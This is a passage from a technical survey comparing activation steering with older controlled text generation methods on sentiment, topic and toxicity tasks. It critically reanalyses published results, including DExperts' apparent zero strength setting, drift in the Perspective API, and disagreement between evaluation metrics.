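The negative prompts are the hard case because the model has to write something it would almost never write by itself. *Click* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reprints Liu and colleagues' results next to those of its own training method. The table below adds results for the unmodified model from Liu and colleagues' original paper. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of continuations that the classifier labeled with the target sentiment. The last shows perplexity when the target was positive.

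| Method | Neutral prompts turned positive | Negative prompts turned positive | Positive prompts turned negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 142.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Further pretraining on web text with the target sentiment | 77.2 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning on reviews with the target sentiment | 79.8 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 64.3 |
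| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 64.0 | 45.8 |
| Click | 96.7 | 85.8 | 90.6 | 57.4 |

DExperts and Click succeed almost equally often on neutral prompts, but Click succeeds more than twice as often as DExperts on negative prompts. Testing only neutral prompts would not have shown the main difference between them.

PPLM's 8.7 percent, already low, may still overstate its effect. The unmodified model scores zero because Liu and colleagues chose prompts that had no positive continuations in their first sample of 25. A fresh sample would probably have included a few, so some of PPLM's successes might have occurred without steering. Its average perplexity is also misleading. Liu and colleagues traced it to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that the method usually produced normal text but sometimes broke down.

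Fine-tuning on reviews beat DExperts on the negative prompts, but its output had higher perplexity. Liu and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned models tended to turn every text towards films. A sentiment classifier doesn't penalise that change of subject, and one trained on film reviews may even be most confident when the text is about films.

Click's much higher score comes from a different kind of training. The model first writes 20 continuations of each training prompt, and a classifier sorts them into those with the wanted sentiment (y⁺) and those without it (y⁻). Click pairs each unwanted text with a wanted one that the model already considers slightly less probable. Training then minimises the usual next-token loss plus a multiple of

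max(0, γ + log P(y⁻ | x) − log P(y⁺ | x))

where *x* is the prompt and γ is a margin. For sentiment, Zheng and colleagues set γ to 15, so the penalty disappears only when the wanted text is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable as the unwanted one. The choice of pairs mattered mostly for fluency. With random pairs the model still turned 84.0 percent of negative prompts positive, but perplexity rose from 57 to 82.

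The comparison may favour Click, though, because Zheng and colleagues used the same classifier to label its training texts and to score its results. Click could therefore learn to produce whatever that classifier labels positive, including texts it mislabels, whereas the small models in DExperts learned from reviews that people had labelled. The 49-point gap seems too large for the classifier's errors to explain entirely, but scores from a second classifier would have been more reliable.

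### Twelve systems run again

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran 12 systems on the same data and scored them the same way. In September 2023 they searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 110 that proposed a new control method. Of these, 44 dealt with sentiment, topic or required keywords, and only ten of those came with public code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others, then added CTRL, PPLM and two chat models that they controlled by prompting, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. None of the 12 adds a steering vector, so the study provides only a baseline for comparison with steering.

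The evaluation used the 35 PPLM prompts, the 5,000 neutral OpenWebText prompts, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. Every system generated three texts for each prompt and target, one per random seed. Three classifiers scored sentiment and another three scored topic, and control effectiveness was the average of their results. The average weights each dataset by size, so the OpenWebText prompts make up 69 percent of it for most systems.

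| System | Sentiment | Topic | Memory (GB) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – | 5 | 0.5 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 137.9 | 1.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 83.6 | 1.4 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% (one topic) | 1.5 | 37.4 |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – | 3.7 | 22.8 |
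| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% (one topic) | 3 | 14.7 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 9.2 | 0.2 |

The times in the table are for sentiment control. Prior CTG and DisCup train prefixes for GPT-2, as in prefix-tuning. BOLT optimizes its changes to the logits separately for each text, and CAT-PAW varies the strength of its guidance by position. Of the systems missing from the table, CTRL reached 40.6 percent on topic, C BART handles only keywords, and Multi CTG was tested only on sentiment and topic together.

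Six of the systems had published scores on one of the same datasets, giving eight old results to compare with the new ones. The correlation between old and new was only 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and it was not statistically significant. Five of the eight scores fell. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do.

The largest fall was for DExperts on the neutral OpenWebText prompts, from 95.4 to 50.5 percent. This result is suspicious because a system whose output doesn't depend on the target would also score 50 percent. If 70 percent of its texts come out positive regardless of the target, it succeeds 70 percent of the time when the target is positive and 30 percent when it is negative, which averages to 50. Any other mixture gives the same average. Across the four datasets, the three classifiers gave DExperts 50.5,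 50.3 and 50.4 percent.

The study's list of settings probably explains the scores. It gives DExperts a strength, α, of 0.0, which cancels the expert and the anti-expert and leaves plain GPT-2. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for positive texts and −3.2 for negative ones. The zero could be a misprint, but the scores are consistent with it. In the original paper, unmodified GPT-2 Large wrote positive texts 50.02 percent of the time on the same prompts. Lorandi and Belz therefore seem to have measured GPT-2 without any control, so the result should not count against DExperts.

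Leaving out this one pair raises the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.74, so the published scores were a much better guide than the lower figure suggests. Seven pairs are still too few for a firm estimate, and some large differences remain. BOLT fell from 80.1 to 64.9 percent on sentiment, and CAT-PAW rose from 49.1 to 76.5 percent on topic.

Multi CTG may have had a similar problem. It had to combine one of two sentiments with one of four topics, and it got the sentiment right 50.1 percent of the time, the topic 24.9 percent and both 12.5 percent. A system whose output didn't depend on its instructions would score 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. The listed settings show no obvious cause here, so it is harder to tell whether the method or the run was at fault.

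### Whether the specialised systems beat prompting

Lorandi and Belz's sentiment results don't support their further conclusion that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. With a one-line instruction and no examples, Llama 2 scored 90.7 percent, less than two points behind Prior CTG, one of the best specialised systems, and far ahead of PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW.

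Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered Llama 2's score from 90.7 percent to 82.1 percent, which suggests that the wording and format of the prompt mattered a good deal. The study used only one instruction and one set of examples for each type of task, so other prompts might have scored higher.

The conclusion is more convincing for topic control. Prior CTG and GeDi both reached about 84 percent, nearly 30 points more than Llama 2. Part of this gap may come from how the test defined the topics. All three classifiers had learned the four categories (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology) from AG News, a news dataset. Llama 2's prompt asked only for a text "with a World topic", without explaining what that category covered. GeDi's own topic tests had also used AG News. Business and World were the weakest topics for most systems, though not for GeDi and Prior CTG.

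The topic scores for PPLM and CAT-PAW aren't comparable with the other systems' scores because these two could handle only Science/Technology, the easiest of the four topics for every model. A fair comparison with Llama 2 would use its score on that topic alone.

A specialised system had its clearest advantage when texts had to include set keywords. C BART, which inserts words into a sentence, included all four required words every time. Llama 2 did so in 27.6 percent of texts, and BOLT, another specialised method, in only 26.7 percent, so C BART's advantage came from its particular design.

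The study standardised the data and the scoring, but the underlying models differed. Most of the specialised systems ran on versions of GPT-2, while the prompted models had 40 and 70 billion parameters. Length limits also varied, from 20 tokens for DisCup to 50 for Prior CTG and 100 for GeDi and Llama 2. The results therefore compare whole systems and can't isolate the effect of prompting. They show that a small specialised system could match a very large prompted one on sentiment with about a twentieth of the memory. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and prompted models have improved enormously since then, so its 55.6 percent on topic doesn't represent current prompted models.

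### When the measures disagree

The ranking of the best systems depends on the classifier. On sentiment, GeDi scored 95.0 and 97.6 percent with two classifiers but 81.0 with the third, while Prior CTG scored between 92.3 and 92.8 with all three. Prior CTG's average is 1.4 points higher. If each text is instead scored by a majority vote of the three classifiers, GeDi leads by 97.4 to 92.4 percent.

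The third classifier came from the developers of Prior CTG, one of the systems being compared. When Lorandi and Belz tested it on customer reviews, it was right about 98 percent of the texts it labeled positive, but it missed 27 percent of the positive reviews. This fits GeDi's scores, which were nearly perfect for negative texts and lower for positive ones. Strictness about positive texts might be useful in a classifier, but in this comparison a classifier supplied by one system's developers determined which system ranked first.

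Topic scores varied even more. PPLM scored nine points higher than Llama 2 with one classifier and 34 points higher with another. Averaging over classifiers reduces the influence of any one of them but doesn't remove errors they share, and two of the three sentiment classifiers were trained on the same collection of film reviews.

Measures of fluency can disagree as well. Perplexity penalises rare words even in good sentences, so Lorandi and Belz also used the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

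SLOR(S) = [ln p(S) − ln u(S)] / |S|

Here p(S) is the probability that a language model gives to the text *S*, u(S) is the product of its tokens' probabilities without context, and |S| is its length in tokens. The second term compensates for rare words. Suppose a model gives "The film was good" a log-probability of −12 and "The film was incandescent" a log-probability of −16, while the context-free values are −24 and −32. With four tokens in each, the perplexities are about 20 and 55, so the first sentence looks more fluent. The SLOR scores are 3 and 4, and higher is better, so SLOR ranks the second sentence above the first.

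In the sentiment test, Falcon with only an instruction ranked 11th of 13 entries on perplexity, with an average of 1,911, but 5th on SLOR. (Different prompt settings count as separate entries.) Low perplexity and high SLOR are both good, so the correlation between the two measures should be close to −1 if they agree. It was −0.07 across all the entries but −0.98 without the two prompted models, so nearly all the disagreement concerned those models.

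Lorandi and Belz attribute this to good but unusual wording, though averaging may be another reason. Perplexity is an exponential, so a few strange texts can dominate the mean. For example, 99 texts with a perplexity of 30 and one with a perplexity of 180,000 average about 1,830. SLOR uses logarithms and is much less sensitive to such cases. A median would have helped to separate the two explanations. A large gap in average perplexity between GPT-2 systems and prompted chat models is weak evidence that their typical quality differs.

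SLOR can be misleading too, because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict and the context-free term doesn't correct for that. CTRL had the highest SLOR for topic control, 15.0, but only 8.5 percent of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59 to 89 percent for the other systems. Its texts could be longer, which explains some of the repetition, but the repetition may still account for part of its high score.

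When a text must have two attributes at once, researchers have usually reported the average of the separate scores, which counts a text with only one attribute as half a success. A user who asks for a positive text about business would presumably count a positive text about football as a failure. Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5 percent of texts and the topic right in 64.9 percent, for an average of 75.2 percent, but it got both right in only 53.9 percent.

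Prior CTG's combined score is close to the 55.5 percent (85.5 percent times 64.9 percent) expected if success on one attribute were unrelated to success on the other. The same calculation predicts 48.8 percent for Llama 2, which scored 48.4. Prior CTG's low combined score therefore doesn't mean that the two attributes interfered with each other. Even a system that controlled each of five unrelated attributes 90 percent of the time would satisfy all five only 59 percent of the time.

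### Why old toxicity scores no longer compare

Jigsaw retrained Perspective, its toxicity classifier, without announcing every update, so the same text could get a different score from one year to the next. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and found that the number that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

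Many of the changes in toxicity scores look like improvements. The score for the fragment "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. But even if the classifier has improved, its scores can't be fairly compared with those from earlier versions. A new method can look less toxic than an old one simply because its developers scored it later.

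Perspective's scores for the same text changed within months. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts, the figure was 23.6 percent. The UDDIA paper had reported scores for rival methods copied from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, so its comparison mixed scores from two versions of Perspective. When all the methods were scored with one version, UDDIA looked worse relative to its rivals than before, and further pretraining on non-toxic text looked better.

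General benchmarks had the same problem. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models by the share of their texts that Perspective classified as toxic. When HELM was about six months old, rescoring the same texts changed the toxicity values of 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Perspective's retraining may also have distorted Han and colleagues' finding that a fixed word bias reduced worst-case toxicity more than DExperts did. Their figure for DExperts is identical to the one in Liu and colleagues' 2021 table. If Han and colleagues copied that figure instead of rescoring the old texts, some or all of the word bias's lead could come from the retrained Perspective giving lower toxicity scores. The simple method's surprising success would then need to be tested again.

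Even when its version was held fixed, Perspective made errors on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. The labels matched on 88 percent of the documents but only 80 percent of the GPT-2 texts, which are the kind of text Perspective scores in the benchmark. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English, and detoxified models can inherit this error.

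*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool. It objects that Perspective often scored systems that had learned from its own labels, and gives DExperts as an example. The objection seems too strong for DExperts, because Liu and colleagues trained its toxicity models on comments labelled by people. But those comments came from a Jigsaw competition, so the models and Perspective may well have learned similar criteria for toxicity. Click's sentiment test is a clearer example of this circularity.

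Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all old texts whenever a new method enters a comparison. This won't be possible with the Perspective API after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as its last day. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score new texts. Researchers who want to compare steering with DExperts or GeDi on toxicity will have to collect texts from every method and score them all with one fixed, publicly available classifier, or with human readers.

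## Direct comparisons of steering and older methods on the same tasks

Early comparisons of steering with older methods rarely used the same model or scoring method for both, partly because researchers copied the older methods' scores from other papers. Some 2026 studies come much closer to a fair test.

### ActAdd's claim to the state of the art

Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for ActAdd in reducing toxicity and in turning negative reviews positive. For toxicity, they drew 1,000 random prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored the continuations with Perspective, repeating the draw five times to test for significance. The closest competing method was PREADD, a 2023 decoding method that runs the model with and without an extra instruction and uses the difference in logits to adjust the next word.

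In their results, disfluency is the perplexity of the continuation given the prompt, and relevance is the similarity in meaning between the continuation and the prompt. Lower is better for toxicity and disfluency.

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | OPT 6.7B | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| Prompting | OPT 6.7B | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| ActAdd | OPT 6.7B | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
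| PREADD-S | OPT 6.7B | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.290 |
| PREADD-D | OPT 6.7B | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 medium | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.329 |
| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 large | 0.185 | 48.3 | – |
| None | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| ActAdd | Llama 3 8B | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

ActAdd's toxicity score on OPT was 16 percent lower than the unsteered model's and 8 percent lower than PREADD-D's. But Turner and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. FUDGE and Air-Decoding ran on versions of GPT-2, and the comparison doesn't include scores for those models without control, so it doesn't show how much toxicity either method removed.

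The PREADD results come from the same OPT model, but perhaps under different conditions. All three OPT rows with an extra instruction have a disfluency above 50, compared with 8.9 for the unsteered model. An instruction alone seems unlikely to make text six times as surprising. The earlier paper may have sampled more varied text or measured perplexity with a different model.

Turner and colleagues also reused the PREADD paper's baselines, as well as its main results. If the unsteered OPT score was one of these older scores, Perspective's retraining could explain part of the drop from 0.134 to 0.112, because later versions of the classifier tended to give lower scores. The Llama 3 figures avoid this problem because that model came out in 2024, after the PREADD paper. On Llama 3, ActAdd lowered toxicity by only 5 percent, with almost no loss of fluency, and this is probably the most trustworthy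 of the nine results.

The choice of baselines also favoured ActAdd. Turner and colleagues left out a method with a published toxicity of 0.043, partly because they couldn't reproduce it and partly because they considered its disfluency of 54.6 too high for practical use. But PREADD-D, which came second in their comparison, had a higher disfluency of 56.6.

The ActAdd paper's sentiment claim covers only turning negative film reviews positive. On the reverse task, another method using the same pretrained model succeeded more often than ActAdd, but its text was less fluent, with a disfluency score of 68.4 against ActAdd's 24.2. Without curves showing how each method trades success against fluency, these results don't establish which is better.

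ActAdd's most striking result came from a test that included no older method, though PPLM, which can also control topic, would have been a natural comparison. At the best layer, the "weddings" vector made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90 percent of its texts, compared with about 2 percent without steering. The effect was smaller for other topics. With single-word vectors for a range of general topics, GPT-3.5 judged that the steered model discussed the target topic 5 to 20 percent more often, except for "art", where the increase was smaller still.

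ActAdd takes so little compute that even a modest effect is useful, but the evidence doesn't establish that it controlled text better than the best decoding methods of its time.

### LM-Steer, a borderline case

Han and colleagues trained their matrix method, LM-Steer, on labelled text and tested it with the GPT-2 family on Liu and colleagues' toxicity and sentiment tasks from 2021. Toxicity in the table is expected maximum toxicity, and the last two columns give the share of texts with the target sentiment.

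| Method | Model size | Toxicity | Negative prompts turned positive | Positive prompts turned negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 117M | 0.296 | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| LM-Steer | 345M | 0.215 | 57.0% | 47.7% |
| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| Fixed word bias | 762M | 0.270 | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| LoRA | 762M | 0.365 | 7.2% | 42.3% |
| DExperts | 762M | 0.314 | 36.4% | 64.0% |
| GeDi | 1.5B | 0.363 | 26.8% | 60.4% |
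| PPLM | 345M | 0.520 | 8.7% | 10.3% |

At the same model size, LM-Steer's success rate was 5 percentage points higher than DExperts' at turning negative prompts positive, but 19 points lower at turning positive prompts negative. A public classifier scored sentiment, so Perspective's retraining can't have affected these figures. The retraining could have affected LM-Steer's lead on toxicity, as with the word bias.

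The comparison with the word bias is more reliable because Han and colleagues ran both methods themselves. Replacing the fixed bias with a matrix lowered toxicity by only 0.021 but raised success on the two sentiment tasks by 16 and 19 points. This fits the earlier suggestion that adapting to context matters less for toxicity than for sentiment.

LM-Steer's apparent advantage over fine-tuning is much less convincing. When LoRA was trained for positive sentiment, only 26.9 percent of its continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 50.0 percent for the unmodified model. When it was trained for negative sentiment, 20.1 percent were positive. LoRA's output therefore hardly depended on the target, and its perplexity was above 150 in both cases. The training run appears to have failed, so these results are weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do.

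The fluency scores are also hard to compare. Han and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, but their figures for DExperts, GeDi and PPLM match those Liu and colleagues obtained with GPT-2 XL. A language model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so using GPT-2 Large to score a steered GPT-2 Large probably favors LM-Steer. LM-Steer's positive texts were also more repetitive than those of DExperts, with 0.46 distinct words relative to length, compared with 0.56.

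Whether any of this counts as evidence about activation steering depends on where one draws the line. If *c* is the final activation and *e* a word's output vector, the word's logit is c · e. LM-Steer changes every output vector from e to e + εNe, where *N* is the learned matrix. The new logit is

c · (e + εNe) = (c + εNᵀc) · e

The left side is an edit to the model's weights, and the right side is the same edit written as a shift in the final activation, with Nᵀ as the matrix *M* from the earlier formula. Either way, the edit changes the logits, so LM-Steer also resembles decoding-time control. No later layer processes the change, so LM-Steer's results are weak evidence about the effects of adding a vector in the middle layers.

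### Steering papers without decoding rivals, and the reverse

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduced a more selective form of steering called LiSeCo. At each layer, they train a linear classifier, or probe, to estimate how toxic or negative a text is from the activation *x*. The estimate is σ(w · x), where *w* is the probe's weight vector and σ is the function that converts any number into a probability. If the estimate is above a chosen limit *p*, LiSeCo adds

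θ = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − w · x] / ‖w‖² · w

If the probe's estimate is below the limit *p*, the method adds nothing. Otherwise it adds θ, the smallest change that brings the estimate down to *p*. For example, if w = (3, 4), x = (1, 0) and p = 0.5, then w · x is 3 and the probe's estimate of the chance of toxicity is 95 percent. The formula gives θ = (−0.36, −0.48), which moves *x* to (0.64, −0.48). This brings w · x to 0 and the estimate to 50 percent. ActAdd would have added the same vector whether the original estimate was 95 percent or 5 percent.

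LiSeCo's guarantee applies to the probe's estimate, not to the text. In tests on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the activations always ended up in the permitted range, and stricter limits produced fewer toxic or negative texts. But even the strictest limits didn't eliminate them, so a model can still write something toxic when the probe classifies every intervened layer as safe.

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with two other steering methods, ActAdd and Linear-AcT, and with prompted versions of the same models. They used the same sampling settings for every method and measured perplexity with a separate model, Qwen 2.5 3B. LiSeCo reduced negativity the most, was competitive on toxicity, and consistently produced natural text. However, the classifier that scored the final texts had also labelled the training data for LiSeCo's probes, which could favour LiSeCo over ActAdd.

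The LiSeCo paper also states that LiSeCo achieves stronger and more reliable control than FUDGE and PPLM, but it lists neither method among its baselines. The omission is unfortunate because LiSeCo and FUDGE are similar. Both train a classifier to evaluate unfinished text, and they differ mainly in whether they use its output to change the activations or the next-word probabilities. Testing both on the same model would have isolated the effect of that difference.

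*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also compares steering methods with one another. On Llama 3.2 1B, a classifier rated 4.40 percent of the unsteered model's texts as toxic. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds vectors to selected attention heads, reduced this to 0.56 percent, and A-LQR reduced it to 0.04 percent. Both had a perplexity of about 12, compared with 8.9 for the unsteered model. A third method, S-PID, matched A-LQR's 0.04 percent but had a perplexity of 192. Because steering methods can differ this much, one method's result against an older method is weak evidence of how the others would compare.

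*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) compares SWAI, a method that changes only the logits, with prompting, GeDi and DExperts. An, Park and colleagues argue that activation steering requires choosing a layer for each architecture and risks damaging fluency, but they didn't run any activation steering in their comparison.

SWAI is still relevant because it is similar to a steering vector at the last layer, which amounts to a word list. An and colleagues score each token by how much more often it appears in texts with the attribute than in texts without it, discounting rare tokens. At each step of generation, they take the model's 100 most likely tokens and add 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores. This makes each favoured token about 4.5 times as likely relative to the rest.

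In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level, and GPT-4o judged the results. SWAI produced the right level 84.5 percent of the time. Prompting alone did so 37.1 percent of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance. For three levels of politeness, the figures were 77.2 percent with SWAI and 56.7 percent with prompting alone. Llama was used as a base model, so the prompting scores don't represent current chat models.

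An and colleagues also tested whether the scores themselves mattered. Shuffling them among the tokens lowered reading-level accuracy by 28 to 46 points. Using the scores for advanced text to generate elementary text lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. Reducing the strength from 1.5 to 1.0 lowered overall accuracy to 64.7 percent, and raising it above 1.5 also reduced accuracy.

If a fixed table of word scores can control reading level and politeness this well, a steering vector that does the same may do little more than change the vocabulary. Steering papers on style should therefore include a word list among their baselines, as Han and colleagues did.

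### Three kinds of control on one modern model

In *Beyond a Global Norm* (July 2026), Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues tested activation steering, classifier-guided decoding and expert decoding on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They aimed to match each user's tolerance for toxic language rather than make all text as mild as possible.

The data came from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Diaconescu and colleagues used Perspective to score each response in six categories, including insults, profanity and threats. A user's sensitivity in a category is the average score of the responses that user rated, with more weight on the ones they disliked:

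sensitivity = Σ dᵢtᵢ / Σ dᵢ

Here tᵢ is the toxicity of response *i* and dᵢ is 1 minus the user's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If a user gives a rating of 0.2 to a response with toxicity 0.6 and a rating of 0.8 to one with toxicity 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the sensitivity is 0.5. If the same user had rated both at 0.5, the sensitivity would be 0.35. The measure is flawed because a user who saw only responses with toxicity 0.6 gets a sensitivity of 0.6 whatever their ratings. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure as much as preference.

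The evaluation compared the model's response to each of 200 test prompts with the response the user had liked best. The error is the average difference between the two responses' toxicity scores across the six categories. Each method was run three times with different random seeds, and the spread below is the standard deviation over those runs.

| Method | What it changes | Reduction in error | Spread |
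|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with examples | Prompt | 47.4% | 7.0 |
| Activation steering | Layers 16 to 22 | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Classifier-guided decoding | Logits | 33.6% | 8.5 |
| Re-ranking, simple distance | Choice among 8 finished texts | 31.2% | 3.9 |
| Expert decoding | Logits | 28.9% | 5.2 |
| Re-ranking, distance adjusted for correlations | Choice among 8 finished texts | 28.5% | 3.9 |
| Rewritten prompt | Prompt | 28.4% | 8.6 |

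Activation steering and classifier-guided decoding were effectively tied. Their averages differ by one point, and the standard error of that difference is about five points with three runs each. Steering's lead of almost six points over expert decoding is more suggestive of a real difference, but three runs are too few to establish one.

Steering's small spread looks like an advantage, but it may come from the set-up. The steered model always chose its most likely next token, which leaves little for a random seed to change. (Classifier-guided decoding also chose the highest-scoring token, though, and its results varied a lot, so something besides sampling must have differed between runs.)

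A method could lower the error by making text milder for everyone, without adapting to the individual. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore removed the average effect and checked whether each user's largest improvements fell in the categories that user was most sensitive to. They compared the match with the result of shuffling profiles among users. Steering and classifier-guided decoding targeted individual sensitivities better than chance, while expert decoding and the winning prompt were close to chance. On fluency, expert decoding had the lowest perplexity, and steering and classifier-guided decoding had moderate values.

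Every method was tested with the same model, prompts and scoring tool, which is a great improvement on the earlier comparisons, but some differences remain. The steering vector came from pairs of preferred and less preferred PRISM responses, with an adjustment for each user, so it drew on the same kind of data that defined the target. Decoding was guided by Detoxify, a general toxicity classifier that was not trained on PRISM users' preferences. Diaconescu and colleagues adapted it only by weighting its scores according to each user's profile.

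The expert decoding in this study also differs from DExperts. It ran Llama three times, twice with added text that demonstrated the wanted and unwanted styles, instead of using specially trained small models. Its results were erratic. At the final strength of 2.2, it reduced the error by only 2.1 percent in a preliminary test but by 28.9 percent in the main one, and strengths of 1.0 or less increased the error. The spread of 5.2 points probably understates how much this method's performance can vary.

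### Aiming for a degree of sentiment

Most sentiment tests measure only whether a text is positive or negative. *SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, in which a model replaces one sentence of a story or review with one that has a specified sentiment between −1 and 1. VADER, a rule-based sentiment analyser, scores the result. One baseline is a modern method similar to CTRL. It trains the model on texts in which a token before each sentence gives that sentence's sentiment to the nearest tenth. None of the baselines is a decoding-time method.

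The results below are for stories. All methods except SenseShift ran on Gemma 2 2B. SenseShift uses a smaller model (0.4 billion parameters) that reads the text on both sides of the gap.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with target | Correct category | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.56 | 0.15 | 37% | 139 |
| Activation steering | 0.56 | 0.18 | 39% | 135 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.43 | 0.44 | 49% | 76 |
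| Instruction tuning with sentiment tokens | 0.21 | 0.74 | 75% | 72 |
| SenseShift | 0.20 | 0.79 | 78% | 54 |

Steering failed almost completely here. If the random targets were spread evenly from −1 to 1, a program that always wrote a perfectly neutral sentence would have an average error of 0.50, lower than steering's 0.56. A program that always wrote a clearly positive sentence would get the category right about 40 percent of the time. Steering did no better on reviews, where its error was 0.54 and it got the category right in 36 percent of cases.

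An ordinary steering vector is poorly suited to this task. Masoudian and colleagues computed the vector from contrasting sentences, which gives a direction from negative to positive but no scale, so the method does not ensure that a particular steering strength produces a sentiment of 0.3. Training with sentiment tokens gives the model thousands of examples of what 0.3 means. These examples also used VADER's own scale, which gave the trained methods an advantage, particularly over prompting.

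Steering may also have been too weak. Its perplexity was slightly lower than prompting's, so the vector was evidently not damaging the text, and a higher strength might have given more control. Llama 3.2 3B did worse in the story test, with a perplexity of 221 and a correlation of 0.08. Its steering results for reviews are less reliable because five of the six figures are identical to those of a much smaller model, which suggests a copying error.

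### What each study held constant

| Study | Older methods tested | Held constant | Main obstacle to a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, toxicity | PREADD, FUDGE, Air-Decoding, prompting | Model, for PREADD and prompting | Rivals' scores came from other papers |
| Han and colleagues | DExperts, GeDi, PPLM, LoRA | Tasks, and model size for DExperts and LoRA | Perplexity scorer and probably Perspective version differed |
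| Cheng and Amo Alonso | Prompting | Model family, sampling and classifiers | No decoding-time method |
| An and colleagues | GeDi, DExperts, prompting | Base models | No activation steering |
| Diaconescu and colleagues | Classifier-guided and expert decoding, prompting, re-ranking | Model, prompts and scoring tool | Methods drew on different data |
| Masoudian and colleagues | Prompting, instruction tuning, sentiment tokens | Model, for all but SenseShift, and scoring tool | No decoding-time method, and possibly weak steering |

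Even the July study compares the methods at single points, not across whole trade-off curves. Diaconescu and colleagues report results for one strength of activation steering and eight strengths of classifier-guided decoding, with those eight tested on a separate set of prompts. Classifier guidance reduced the error by 21 percent at the lowest strength. It reduced the error by 34 percent at the strength they chose, which was ten times higher, with only slightly higher perplexity. The next strength up reduced the error by 27 percent and almost tripled the perplexity. Classifier guidance could therefore have looked clearly worse than steering, which reduced the error by 34.6 percent, or equal to it, depending on how carefully someone had tuned it.

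## Large benchmarks scored by language models

The comparisons so far covered a handful of attributes, mostly sentiment and toxicity, and a method that handles those well may fail on others. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on a much wider range. In this benchmark, a model answers an ordinary question while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a language model then scores the answer. Prompting easily beat every method the paper classed as steering, and several later papers have used the same benchmark to argue that these results underrate steering.

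### How AxBench works

The concepts are short descriptions of features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The descriptions are published on the website Neuronpedia and were usually written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of them for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter version (2B) and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version (9B). About two thirds of the concepts relate to ordinary text and the rest to code or mathematics. Some are concrete, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", but others are so vague that it is hard to know what would count, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

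Each concept comes with 144 training examples, which cost less than a cent to make. In half of them, GPT-4o mini answers instructions from a single genre (text, code or mathematics) and includes the concept. In the other half, Gemma answers different instructions from all three genres in its usual way. A mean-difference vector therefore picks up differences in model and genre as well as the concept, which may partly explain its low scores.

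For the test, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests. The steered model answers each one at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. The researchers use five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and method, and compute the reported score from the other five.

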